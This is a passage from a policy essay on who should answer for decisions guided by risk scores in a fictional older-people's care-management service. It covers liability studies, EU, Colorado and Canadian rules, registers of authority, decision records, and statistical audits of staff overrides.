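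The point about fairness applies to punishment but not to explanation. It would be unfair to dismiss a new director for last year's errors, but a council can reasonably ask her to explain them, because she has the records and can prevent further errors.

Joan's case shows that a decision right doesn't always give control, because her manager's target and time limit leave her little real authority. Accountability should follow real authority, so the manager should answer for a good part of what Joan misses. People without authority can still have something to answer for. An Australian assessor who keeps seeing unsuitable funding levels cannot change them, but she can report them, and it's fair to ask whether she did.

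People plausibly use their decision rights better when they must answer for them, but there is little evidence for this in the field. In the veterans' service, a threat of extra oversight did not produce more case reviews. Staff who face consequences can also learn to protect themselves instead of their patients. But a manager who never has to explain a threshold has little reason to look at it again.

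The principle should therefore change to require an explanation from anyone who has the relevant records or the power to fix the problem. Blame and sanctions should depend on a person's real authority and on what they knew or should have known.

### Four cases

The four cases below come from the fictional county service, and each ends with an older person in hospital.

- **A wrong score followed.** A data feed fails and the software misses two of Mrs Okafor's hospital stays. Her score falls below the threshold, and her care manager relies on it and does not propose her for a referral place.
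- **A right score overridden.** Mr Hale's score is correctly above the threshold. His care manager opts him out of a call because his daughter said last month that he had moved in with her. He has since gone back to living alone.
- **A score never seen.** Mr Brandt's score is above the threshold, but the software sends his name to the account of a care manager who has left. Nobody else sees it and nobody phones.
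- **A threshold set too high.** The service director approves a threshold that only nine people a month pass, so seven of the 16 places for high-scoring people stay empty.

The table sets out what each party should answer for.

| | Wrong score followed | Right score overridden | Score never seen | Threshold too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care manager | Any sign of the hospital stays that she saw or should have seen | Her reasons, and whether she should have checked that the news was current | Only what she knew about Mr Brandt from other sources | Reporting the problem if she noticed it |
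| Supervisor (the lead nurse) | Whether care managers check records before relying on a score | Whether her monthly checks would catch out-of-date reasons | Handing over the caseload when the care manager left | Passing on reports of empty places |
| Organisation | Monitoring the data, suspending the score and finding others affected | Giving staff current records and a quick way to reverse an opt-out | Closing old accounts and noticing calls that never happened | The threshold itself, through the director who approved it and the manager who proposed it |
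| Vendor | The fault, if it was in the software, and a prompt warning to customers | Usually nothing | Any alert for unopened names that it had promised | Accurate figures on how many people each threshold selects |
| Funder | Whether its budget allowed for checks on the data | Nothing, unless its payments rewarded opt-outs | Usually nothing | The number of places, if it paid for too few |

Mrs Okafor's admission to hospital does not by itself show that the score was wrong. If the software had all her records and correctly put her risk at 10%, she may simply have been one of the ten in every 100 such people who go into hospital. The service would then have to explain a sad outcome to her family, but not an error. With her hospital stays missing from the records, her care manager's share of the responsibility depends on what the care manager could see. One who could open the hospital letters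 has more to answer for than one who received only the score.

The outcome is an equally poor guide to whether an override was right. Suppose a care manager rightly opts out ten people who already have all the support the programme could give, and each has a 40% risk of admission. About four of them will still be admitted. If her supervisor treats each of those admissions as a mistake, she will soon stop opting people out. In Mr Hale's case, the fair test is whether month-old information was good enough when she relied on it.

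The threshold probably causes the most harm and draws the least blame. Leaving seven places empty each month means 84 people a year miss outreach. If outreach would have cut each person's risk of admission by eight percentage points, leaving them out causes about seven admissions, compared with an average of 0.08 for a single mistaken override of the same kind. Yet Mr Hale's file names a care manager and records a decision that looks wrong in hindsight, while nothing in the files of the 84 people connects them with the threshold.

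A contract can clarify the vendor's share of responsibility, for example by setting a deadline for reporting faults. It shouldn't let the organisation pass all responsibility to the vendor, because the vendor did not choose the threshold or the care managers' workload.

### Does following a score protect staff from blame?

How staff use a score may depend on who they expect to be blamed, whether or not that blame would be fair. The best recent evidence comes from hypothetical medical cases, none of them about care management.

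Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description did not mention AI. That share fell only slightly, to 50%, when an AI system had also missed the bleed, but rose to nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

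When both had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third.

The same research team later tested whether it matters when the radiologist reads the scan. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors again considered a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. This fell to 53% when the radiologist also read it beforehand. A care manager could likewise note her own view before opening a score, as the Colorado teams in effect did when they read the allegation first. But the mock jurors may have been rewarding visible effort, since the radiologist missed the bleed in both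 versions.

Some of the blame for rejecting advice may be for departing from normal practice. Tacconelli and colleagues separated the two using a case in which a cancer patient came to harm after chemotherapy. They varied whether an AI system recommended the standard dose and whether the doctor followed that recommendation. They asked 1,202 US adults to rate how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. The average ratings were as follows.

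| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Participants rated doctors 0.42 points higher when they gave the dose the AI recommended, whichever dose that was, and 0.29 points higher when they gave the standard dose. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, these effects worked against each other, and participants saw no meaningful difference between doctors who followed the recommendation and doctors who did not. The 248 German doctors in the study also rated a colleague lower for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it (5.31 against 6.03). Their ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts.

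This suggests that the service's written procedure matters for a care manager. If the procedure is to phone everyone above the threshold, opting someone out departs from both the score and normal practice. If it lists good reasons for opting people out, she can show that she followed it. This is an inference from a cancer case, but writing such a list takes little effort.

When people blame a computer, they may pass that blame to a person once they learn that the computer cannot be at fault in law. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, gave 199 US mock jurors cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, such as lost data. About 36% gave the AI system some of the fault. The researchers then told the jurors that only the victim, the user and the organisation that deployed the system could be at fault. In 27% to 73% of the responses that had blamed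 the AI, depending on how the researchers counted, some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim. The range is too wide to say how common this is, and a nurse using her employer's software is not quite the same as an independent user. The study is still some of the most direct evidence for the kind of shift Elish describes.

People also may not act on their judgments of responsibility. In the experiment reported in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (2025), participants held decision-makers less responsible when they followed a person's advice than when they followed an AI's, but did not punish them any less.

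In all the medical cases the patient had come to harm, so these studies cannot show how often a real doctor or care manager would face blame. They suggest an incentive to follow high scores. A care manager who makes a needless call loses 20 minutes, and probably nobody complains. If she opts a patient out and the patient goes into hospital, she has to defend herself. Some psychiatrists already worry about being blamed. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one predicted that if a doctor trusted a machine and the patient died by suicide, it would be "still the psychiatrist's fault".

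### What professional regulators expect

Regulators mostly agree with that psychiatrist. The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, holds them responsible for the decisions they make with AI. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, took the same view in 2024 and advised doctors to be ready to explain why they followed or rejected an AI's output. Social Work England's 2019 standards make social workers accountable for the quality of their practice and for their decisions, whether or not they use software. The 2018 code for UK nurses also requires them to raise concerns about patient safety and the level of care where they work.

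Real cases are beginning to appear. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol. The article reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's health service had received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, and that the General Medical Council had received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI. Both the article and the review advise clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to give a reason other than that the system made it.

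This is good advice for an individual, and the duty to raise concerns gives staff who cannot override a score a useful way to respond. But these regulators can discipline only the people they register. An analyst who chose a poor outcome to predict, or a manager who set an impossible workload, may not belong to any of these professions. If professional regulation were the main form of accountability for risk scores, Joan would have to answer for a decision long before whoever set her target did. Employers, auditors and lawmakers have to hold to account the people these regulators cannot discipline.

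### What the person scored can ask for

The patient usually has the most at stake and can also be part of the forum. She can question a decision only if she knows that somebody made it and why. To change it, she needs a way to correct her records, have a person review the decision, and appeal.

European law has the most detailed rules on explaining the reasons for a decision. The SCHUFA ruling treated some scores as automated decisions but left open how much people could learn about them, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes. The EU's Court of Justice addressed that question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

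According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may help. If the organisation believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot rule out access in every case involving a trade secret.

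A care management service could meet this standard in a few sentences: "We estimated your risk of going into hospital at 24%, and we phone people at 30% or above. The estimate used your age, your medicines and one hospital stay in the past year. A second stay would have raised it to 33%." A woman who had been in hospital twice that year would see at once that a stay was missing. The explanation would be less useful to someone who was struggling at home but whose data were right, because it covers only what the model uses.

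In the United States, Colorado has passed a law that also covers selection for health care services. The law replaces the state's 2024 AI Act and takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The table compares the law's text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, with the rights the GDPR usually gives people when a significant decision is solely automated.

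| | GDPR | Colorado law |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The organisation must tell people that it makes such decisions | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Reasons | An explanation on request, as in C-203/22 | A plain description of the decision and the tool's role, within 30 days of an adverse outcome |
| Correction | Inaccurate personal data | Inaccurate personal data, but not predictions or scores |
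| Human review | A person must look at the case on request | A trained person with authority to change the decision must review it on request, as far as is "commercially reasonable" |
| Appeal | The person can contest the decision, complain to a regulator or go to court | The organisation reconsiders, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law |

Colorado's law is unusually clear that a reviewer must consider the relevant evidence available, understand the main factors behind the output, and not default to it. Joan's three-minute reviews would not meet this standard. The law also goes further than the GDPR rights in one respect by covering decisions that a score materially influences, even if a person makes the final choice.

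The new Colorado law is weaker in other respects. Organisations can use the phrase "commercially reasonable" as an excuse to refuse a review, and patients cannot sue under the law. Nguyen and colleagues note that, for discrimination claims under existing state law, the new law divides fault between developers and the organisations that use their tools according to each one's share. According to an earlier summary by the Colorado General Assembly, some entities are exempt, so a clinic or insurer would have to check whether the law applies to it.

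### People who never hear from the service

Most of these rights are easiest to use after a refusal. A family in the nH Predict case could appeal because they knew the insurer had stopped paying. An older Australian can ask for a review because she knows what funding level she received. Appeal rights in US Medicare and Medicaid generally begin when an insurer refuses, cuts or ends a service.

Nobody applies for outreach, so a person whose score is below the threshold receives no refusal. If she later goes into hospital, it looks like bad luck. She can't compare herself with a neighbour who got a call, because she doesn't know about the call. An error in her records may also keep her score low for years. She and a care manager are best placed to notice it, but she is never shown her score and the two of them never meet.

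Colorado's law might help in principle. It counts a decision that denies someone "selection for" a service as an adverse outcome, and it covers tools that influence decisions by ranking people. But a service could argue that it made no decision about a woman whose name its staff never saw. It could also rely on the law's exception for routine triage, though not where triage materially influences who gets a service. The attorney general has to issue rules by 1 January 2027, which may settle some of these questions. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the new law drops the old one's requirement for impact assessments, which could have been a chance to ask about people whom a tool leaves out.

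Individual letters are impractical. In 2017 North Carolina's programme would have had to write to about 1.74 million people below its threshold. Most of them had little need for a care manager, and a monthly notice about their risk of going into hospital would have worried many for no benefit.

A service can more easily publish a plain account of how it chooses people, answer anyone who asks about their own score, and accept proposals from patients and relatives. In the fictional county, only a care manager or family doctor can propose someone for the four referral places. Accepting requests from patients would require little more than the lead nurse's time, and each request would give the service a reason to check that person's records.

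Self-referral will still favour people who read public notices and are comfortable asking for help. A man who lives alone and rarely sees a doctor may have few records and a low score, and may not know that the service exists. He is unlikely to complain, so the programme board or an outside body has to ask about people like him unprompted.

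## Recording who may decide and what they decided

A service needs two records. A register of authority lists who may do what with the score, within what limits and between which dates. A decision record stores, for a single decision, the score shown, who decided, what they decided and why. To find out why nobody phoned a particular man, for example, the programme board needs a record that the software scored him, that his score was below the threshold and that nobody proposed him. It also needs to know who could have proposed him that month.

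The board needs both the decision records and the register to check whether the person who opted a patient out of a call had the right to do so. The decision records show who made the decision, and the register shows who was allowed to make it.

### A register of authority

The table of rights for the fictional county service used job titles. A register adds names and dates. Here is part of the register for September 2026.

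| Right | Holder | Limits | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See scores, opt people out, propose calls | Ruth Bell, care manager | Patients of four practices | March 2024 | Open |
| See scores, opt people out, propose calls | Paul Trent, care manager | Patients of three practices | February 2023 | 31 July 2026 |
| Phone people on the list | Two outreach workers | Names and phone numbers, no scores | January 2025 | Open |
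| Approve calls below the threshold | Omar Haddad, lead nurse | Four places a month | May 2022 | Open |
| Approve calls below the threshold | Carol Finch, deputy | Haddad's places, while he is on leave | 7 September 2026 | 18 September 2026 |
| Change the threshold | Service director | On the programme manager's proposal | June 2025 | Open |
| Change the model | Analyst | With the board's approval | January 2024 | Open |
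| Suspend the score | Haddad or the programme manager, acting alone | The board checks within two weeks | May 2022 | Open |

Trent has left, but his row stays in the register because someone may later question a decision he made in June. If the service had compared its call list with the register each month, it would have noticed that Mr Brandt's name was going to someone who no longer worked there. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes a question on whether federal departments have a process to grant, monitor and revoke access to a system.

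Software permissions can differ from the decision rights people actually hold, so copying them into the register can introduce errors. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, Australia's aged care software still lets an assessor change one ongoing funding level to another, although the rules forbid it. A register copied from that software would list a right that assessors no longer have. A copied register could also omit a right, for example when a policy lets nurses add patients but the software has no button for it.

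*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues that evidence of oversight consists of a named reviewer, what that person may decide, what should make them step in and whom they can turn to. An organisation chart is no substitute for these details.

### One patient's decision record

Mrs Doyle is 84 and has diabetes. On 1 September the software estimated her risk of an unplanned admission within a year at 22%. The threshold for a call is 30%, so none was due. A week later a pharmacist told Ruth Bell that Mrs Doyle's husband, who used to give her insulin, had moved into a nursing home, and Bell proposed a call.

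| Field | Question it answers | Entry for Mrs Doyle |
|---|---|---|
| Score as shown | What did staff see? | 22% |
| Model version and threshold | Which rules produced the result? | Version 3.2, threshold 30% |
| Time of the score | How old was it? | 1 September 2026, 02:10 |
| Data used | What could the model have taken into account? | Records received by 28 August, including one hospital stay |
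| Worker's own view | What did she think before seeing the score? | Call (9 September, 10:12) |
| Who saw the score | Who had the chance to act? | Ruth Bell, 9 September, 10:14 |
| Action called for | What would have happened without her? | No call |
| Action taken | What did she decide? | Call, using a referral place |
| Reason | Why did she depart from the score? | Code: risk higher than the score. Note: "Husband gave her insulin. He moved into a nursing home on 3 September." |
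| Second sign-off | Who approved it? | Carol Finch, 10 September |
| Later changes | Has anyone altered the record? | 16 September: Bell corrected the date of the move to 2 September; the first version is still visible |

Finch's approval counts only because the register shows she was standing in for Haddad that week. A year later, when Haddad is back and Finch may have another job, nobody could check this from the decision record alone.

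The service has to store the score Bell saw, because calculating it again later may give a different number. The study of faulty scores in Allegheny County was possible only because the researchers could compare the original scores with recalculated ones. The data field also makes it possible to judge Bell fairly. If a letter about a hospital stay on 25 August arrives on 12 September, anyone who opens Mrs Doyle's chart in October will see the letter and may think Bell and the software both ignored it.

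Bell left the score at 22%. Her reason code comes from a list based on the three kinds of override: the risk differs from the score, the action does not suit the person, or the person needs help for some other reason. The service can later compare overrides of the first kind with patients' outcomes, without including people like Karl, who was in hospice care.

### Which fields are worth the trouble?

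Many services would accept most of these fields but record a decision only when staff override the score. This saves time but makes the overrides very hard to interpret. Thirty overrides in a year is a rate of 50% if staff considered 60 people, but only 5% if they considered 600. The service also cannot compare the patients whose scores staff overrode with those whose scores they accepted.

Recording agreement should take one click, with no reason needed in most cases. If more is required, people soon make empty entries. Assessors using the Australian software cannot finish without ticking a box on every page to confirm that they have reviewed the information and that it is correct. Every completed assessment therefore has these ticks, whether the assessor was careful or hurried. A better method is to have the software log whether somebody opened the patient's records, and to ask for a reason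 in perhaps one agreement in 20, chosen at random.

The most demanding field to record is the worker's own view before seeing the score. Suppose a care manager's final decisions match the score in 90 of 100 cases. If her first view matched it in 88, the score may have made little difference to her. If her first view matched it in only 60, the score must have changed at least 30 decisions. Without a record of her first view, these two possibilities can't be told apart. Even the Colorado teams, who took notes, did not record a decision before seeing the score.

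A monthly call list makes it harder for a care manager to record her own view before she knows the score, because everyone on the list has a high one. The service would have to mix in some people from below the threshold, hide the scores until she had entered her view, and pay for the extra time. She may also become reluctant to change her mind after writing it down. The field is therefore better suited to an occasional sample than to every case, except for proposals like Bell's, where the worker has a view before she looks at the score.

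### How reason codes decay

Reasons recorded as codes are easy to count, but they can omit an important fact that free text would capture. Hospitals have long experience with such codes because their prescribing software warns doctors about drug interactions and often asks for a reason when they dismiss a warning. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings, and the reasons they choose are often as broad as "will monitor" or "benefit outweighs risk", which fit almost any patient. A doctor with patients waiting picks the first option that closes the box, and has little reason to choose more carefully if nobody responds to the answers.

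Recorded reasons are less reliable when the options overlap. In the Australian software, an assessor whose client qualifies for home support but does not want it must choose one of nine reasons, including "Means testing", "Other care arrangements", "Did not wish to specify" and "Other. Please specify". If a woman declined because she was worried about the fees and had asked her niece to help instead, three assessors could reasonably choose three different reasons. The department would then have trouble counting the people who declined because of fees.

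Vague codes can also hide a fault in the model. Suppose a data feed fails at a large service, and staff override 40 scores in a month because a hospital stay is missing. If they all choose the code for missing data, the analyst can see the pattern and look for the cause. If 36 of them choose "other", she sees only four overrides for missing data and has to read the notes on the rest to find the problem, which won't work if staff left the notes blank.

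A workable compromise is a list of about six codes plus one sentence of free text for every override. The lead nurse can read the "other" entries each quarter, add codes for common reasons and drop codes that nobody uses. Staff also need to hear when their reasons lead to a repair, since that is probably the best motive for giving good reasons.

### Recording that nobody acted

Nobody at the service made a decision about Mr Brandt, so a system that creates a record only when someone makes a decision would hold nothing about him. The software should create a record for each person it scores, and staff should add to that record. If a person scores above the threshold and nobody has opened their record after ten working days, the software can mark it "not seen" rather than "agreed".

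For people below the threshold, the record needs only the score, the model version, the threshold and the date. If the county has 20,000 older residents, monthly scoring would produce 240,000 records a year. Recording these four items takes no staff time and little storage, and it lets the programme board look for people who never get a call.

### Objections from staff and patients

Recording decisions is manageable if the form is short. Suppose the county's care managers consider 30 people a month, agree with the score for 24 and depart from it for six. If they spend five seconds recording each agreement and two minutes recording each departure, the total is 14 minutes a month. For the Oregon clinicians, a one-minute explanation of every changed score would have added about 115 hours to their review.

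More seriously, this effort falls mainly on overrides. If agreeing takes five seconds and disagreeing takes two minutes, the form gives staff a small reason to agree, and they will notice it when they are tired. Asking for a reason for some agreements too reduces the difference but does not remove it.

Staff may also write override notes to protect themselves. A lawyer cannot attack a note that says only "clinical judgment", but the service cannot learn from it either. In the nH Predict case the court ordered an insurer to hand over staff evaluation records, so no employer can promise that override notes will stay private. An employer can promise not to appraise staff by how many scores they override, and can lock each record once it is complete so that nobody can improve the stated reason after a patient has come to harm. Australian assessors, for example, cannot edit a finalised assessment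 unless the delegate returns it. Locking also protects careful staff, because the record shows what they knew when they decided.

The surveillance objection is harder to answer. A log of when Joan opened and closed each file would show that she spent three minutes on each. Her manager could use it to demand two minutes, but a patient's family could use it to show that she had no time to reach page 140. The register of authority should therefore list who may read the log and for what purpose. An auditor may need the exact times, but a line manager usually does not. The records should also cover managers, including whoever set each nurse's workload.

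Mrs Doyle also has an interest in privacy, as does her husband, whose move to a nursing home is now in her record. She may ask to read the record. Bell's note is acceptable because it contains only the fact that changed the decision, rather than a page about the couple's marriage.

### Public registers of algorithms

Several governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. These list tools, so they complement a register of who may decide but cannot replace it.

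The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for publishing a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. According to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. They must give the role of the senior person accountable for the tool. OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* reports that the standard became mandatory for central departments and arm's-length public bodies in 2025, and counts 125 records. The government had published just over 50 by May 2025, according to its *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The government only encourages other public bodies to use the standard, so a county that chooses whom to phone need not publish a record.

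Canada released its first federal register of AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations. Each entry includes the system's purpose, main users, developer, capabilities, data sources and results, and 86% of the systems were for internal use. The study found that entries rarely explained how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. Many did not mention uncertainty, even for systems that classify people's documents. The paper concludes that the register offers "visibility without contestability".

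That criticism is fair for systems that influence decisions about people, but many entries are for tools that search or summarise documents, where there may be no decision to contest. The study also covers only what the register contains. Officials may well have clear rights to override some of these systems, but the public cannot learn this from the register.

US federal agencies have similar duties. In April 2025, the White House budget office told them in Memorandum M-25-21 to publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI. For "high-impact" uses, it also required human oversight and a way to appeal, but it did not require agencies to record each reviewer's reasons.

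A care management service could improve on these registers by publishing its register of authority online with job titles instead of names. A patient's daughter could then learn that a care manager can propose a call and that the lead nurse approves it.

### What the law requires in each case

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed logging rules. The main one, *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, and the logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system. Only systems for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, must log which people checked the result. A tool that sets an older person's home care funding could therefore comply without logging who reviewed its result or why they agreed with it.

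The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must also suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This is easier if the register already gives someone the authority to do this. Employers must tell affected workers before introducing a system. *Article 19* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets the same six-month minimum for suppliers.

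None of these duties applies yet. Like the Act's oversight rules, they will begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets a date of 2 August 2028. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private insurer could therefore use an old scoring system for years without keeping the required logs.

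Canada requires more. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, federal departments must document the decisions of their automated systems and complete and publish an impact assessment. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision. The assessment includes questions about whether the audit trail identifies the authorised decision-maker, the system version and every recommendation, whether there is a process to log overrides, and whether the system can produce reasons for its recommendations. It does not include a question about whether the officer recorded reasons for accepting or rejecting those recommendations.

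The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* awards a department up to 77 points for precautions, including audit trails. If the department earns at least 80% of those points, the tool cuts its risk score by 15%. A department could lose 15 points, the value of about eight average questions, and still qualify, so it can answer "no" when asked about an override log and still get the full reduction.

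The reduction can move a system to a lower level. A system with 90 of the 169 possible risk points, or 53%, is at Level III of four, but the reduction brings it down to 45% and Level II. Before an amendment in June 2025, the directive required a person to make the final decision at Level III but not at Level II. A department could therefore qualify to take people out of that decision partly by giving good answers about its logs and other precautions.

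FHIR, a common standard for health data, includes a format called Provenance, which stores who created or changed an item, when, and on whose behalf. In FHIR's widely used fourth version, Provenance has an optional field for a reason, but the suggested codes are for purposes such as treatment or payment and would not show why Bell thought 22% was too low.

| Rule | Log for each case? | Who decided? | The person's reasons? |
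|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | Only for remote biometric identification | No |
| Canada's directive and assessment | Yes | The assessment asks about it | No |
| UK transparency standard | No, one record per tool | No, only the role of the person accountable for the tool | No |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Not specified | Not specified | No |
| FHIR Provenance | Only if a service chooses to use it | Yes | Optional |

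Other duties fill part of this gap. Nurses and social workers have to keep proper notes about their patients, and the EU court's ruling on credit scores gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. But Bell's ordinary notes might not mention the score when they explain why she phoned Mrs Doyle, and an auditor could not then tell from them that she had overridden anything.

Six months is also too short for most risk scores. Nobody can fully check a one-year prediction made in September 2026 until September 2027, and by then a service that kept its logs only for the six-month minimum would have deleted them. The AI Act also requires a period that suits the system's purpose, which arguably means more than a year for such a score. Two years would allow time for late hospital data and most complaints. After that, the service can delete the names and notes and keep the scores,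 actions and reason codes.

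## Auditing decisions guided by a score

With a register of authority and a set of decision records, an auditor can review hundreds of cases and judge how well a service uses its score. An audit of the model checks whether the score predicts what it should and does so equally well for different groups. An audit of authority checks whether the people who made the decisions had the right to make them and could use it in practice. An audit of results checks whether people are better off, including those the service did not phone.

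A service can pass one of these audits and fail another. Nothing was wrong with Mr Brandt's score, so an audit of the model would have missed that the software sent his name to an unused account. A care manager can also use her decision rights exactly as intended and still phone people who gain nothing from a call.

### Why an override rate is hard to interpret

The share of scores that staff override is the easiest figure to produce, but it is ambiguous. A rate near zero may mean that the score is good or that staff cannot realistically disagree with it. A high rate can come from a poor score, careless staff or staff who know their patients well.

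An auditor can learn more from cases that almost anybody would have overridden than from the override rate alone. Suppose 12 people on a county's call lists last year had already moved into nursing homes when the lists arrived. If care managers removed 11 of them, a low override rate elsewhere is reassuring, but if they removed none, they probably weren't checking. A service with no such errors could give staff old cases with deliberately altered scores and count how many they catch. Staff who know about the test will look harder than usual, so the count will overstate how many they normally catch.

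### Comparing people with similar scores

A fuller audit compares people whose scores staff followed with people whose scores they overrode:

1. Sort people into narrow bands by score.
2. Within each band, separate the cases where staff followed the score from those where they overrode it, and leave out cases where nobody saw the score.
3. Keep removals from the list apart from additions to it.
4. Compare how many people in each set had the outcome, and calculate a margin of error.
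5. Repeat the comparison by team or worker, by reason code and by patient group, as far as the numbers allow.

The risk bands have to be narrow. If a band runs from 20% to 60%, staff who drop everyone below 30% will seem to have good judgment even though they have only followed the score.

An audit can also mislead if it includes cases where nobody saw the score. An earlier draft of the Colorado child protection study included 544 children whose cases went to an overflow group that never used the tool. Grimon and Mills found that these cases had created a misleading pattern in how investigations varied with the score, and removed them.

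Suppose a large service looks back at 400 people with predicted risks of 30% to 35%, all of them above its threshold. Staff dropped 100 from outreach, and 20 of those (20%) went into hospital within a year. Of the 300 people they kept, 90 (30%) did. The gap is 10 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.2 × 0.8/100 + 0.3 × 0.7/300) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 points.

The 95% interval is 10 ± 1.96 × 4.8, or about 1 to 19 points. Staff therefore probably used information the score lacked to drop people at lower risk than those they kept, but the size of that difference in risk is very uncertain.

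Below the threshold, staff are right about risk if the people they add are admitted to hospital more often than others in the same band. Suppose 200 people have scores of 20% to 25%, and staff add 20 of them to the list. Seven of the 20 (35%) are admitted, compared with 36 of the other 180 (20%). This gap of 15 points is larger than the one for removals, but its confidence interval runs from about −7 to 37 points because staff added so few people. A single figure for all overrides would hide the fact that the service has fairly good evidence about its removals and very little about its additions.

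Breaking the results down by group can reveal a problem that the average hides. Suppose 30 of the 100 people whom staff dropped spoke little English, and nine of those 30 (30%) were admitted to hospital, compared with 11 of the other 70 (16%). Staff may have mistaken confusion on the phone for a refusal. The difference could still be due to chance, so the sensible next step is to read the 30 files.

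Comparisons between groups can mislead when the score is wrong for one of them. At Penn Medicine, Weissman and colleagues found that the scores tended to underestimate Black patients' risk and overestimate white patients' risk. If staff using a score with this error drop more white than Black patients from the same score band, they may be correcting the error rather than favouring Black patients.

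An auditor who makes enough comparisons will find apparent problems by chance. Four teams, five score bands and two directions of override make 40 comparisons, and about two of them will fall outside a 95% interval even if nothing is wrong. Auditors can reduce these false alarms by choosing the few comparisons that matter most before looking at the data.

### The outcomes nobody sees

The 10-point gap is a difference in risk. It doesn't show whether staff were right to drop those 100 people, because that depends on how much a call would have helped them. Auditors can't observe this, since they see outcomes only under the decision staff made, which is known as the selective labels problem.

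| | Admitted with outreach | Admitted without outreach |
|---|---|---|
| 300 people kept | 90 (30%) | Unknown |
| 100 people dropped | Unknown | 20 (20%) |

The service would have recorded these same figures even if the effects of outreach had been very different. Outreach may have cut the risk of admission from 38% to 30% for the people staff kept, and would have cut it only from 20% to 19% for those they dropped. In that case, outreach prevented 24 admissions, and dropping the 100 people caused one. Outreach could instead have cut the first group's risk only from 31% to 30%, when it would have cut the second group's from 20% to 10%. In that case, outreach prevented three admissions, and dropping the 100 people caused ten.

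Outreach that works also makes staff look worse at judging risk than they are. In the first story, the people staff kept would have had a risk 18 points higher than those they dropped without outreach, but outreach reduced the gap to 10 points.

Outreach also complicates the audit of the model. If the average predicted risk in the band was 32%, the model predicted 128 admissions among the 400 people, but 110 occurred. Either outreach prevented some admissions or the model overestimates risk. People below the threshold whom nobody phoned provide a cleaner check because outreach didn't affect their outcomes, but they test only the model's low scores.

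### Ways around the problem

A service can audit decisions without waiting for outcomes by having a second care manager review a random sample of files, mixing cases where the first care manager followed the score with cases where she overrode it. The reviewer sees neither the score nor the first decision. If she disagrees with 30 of 100 decisions, but two people reviewing the same files blind disagree with each other on 25, her rate of disagreement is only slightly higher than theirs. Reviewers can share a mistaken belief, though, and they see only what is in the file, so they may miss good reasons that someone who spoke to the patient never wrote down.

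Random allocation near the threshold deals with the missing outcomes directly. When suitable people outnumber places, the service draws lots among those whose scores lie just above or below the threshold, and later compares the people it phoned with those it did not. It would need about 470 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in admissions from 30% to 22%, so the fictional county would have to pool its results with those of other services.

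Random selection can also test overrides. If staff drop people from the call list because they think the risk is low, the service can phone a random half of them anyway and begin to learn how such people fare when called. The test should leave out people whom staff removed because a call would have been unwelcome.

A service that will not assign calls at random can estimate their effect by comparing outcomes for people just above the score threshold with outcomes for people just below it. The two groups are nearly alike, but far more people in the first group get a call. This method works only if staff cannot alter scores to move people across the threshold, and it does not measure the effect on people with much higher or lower scores.

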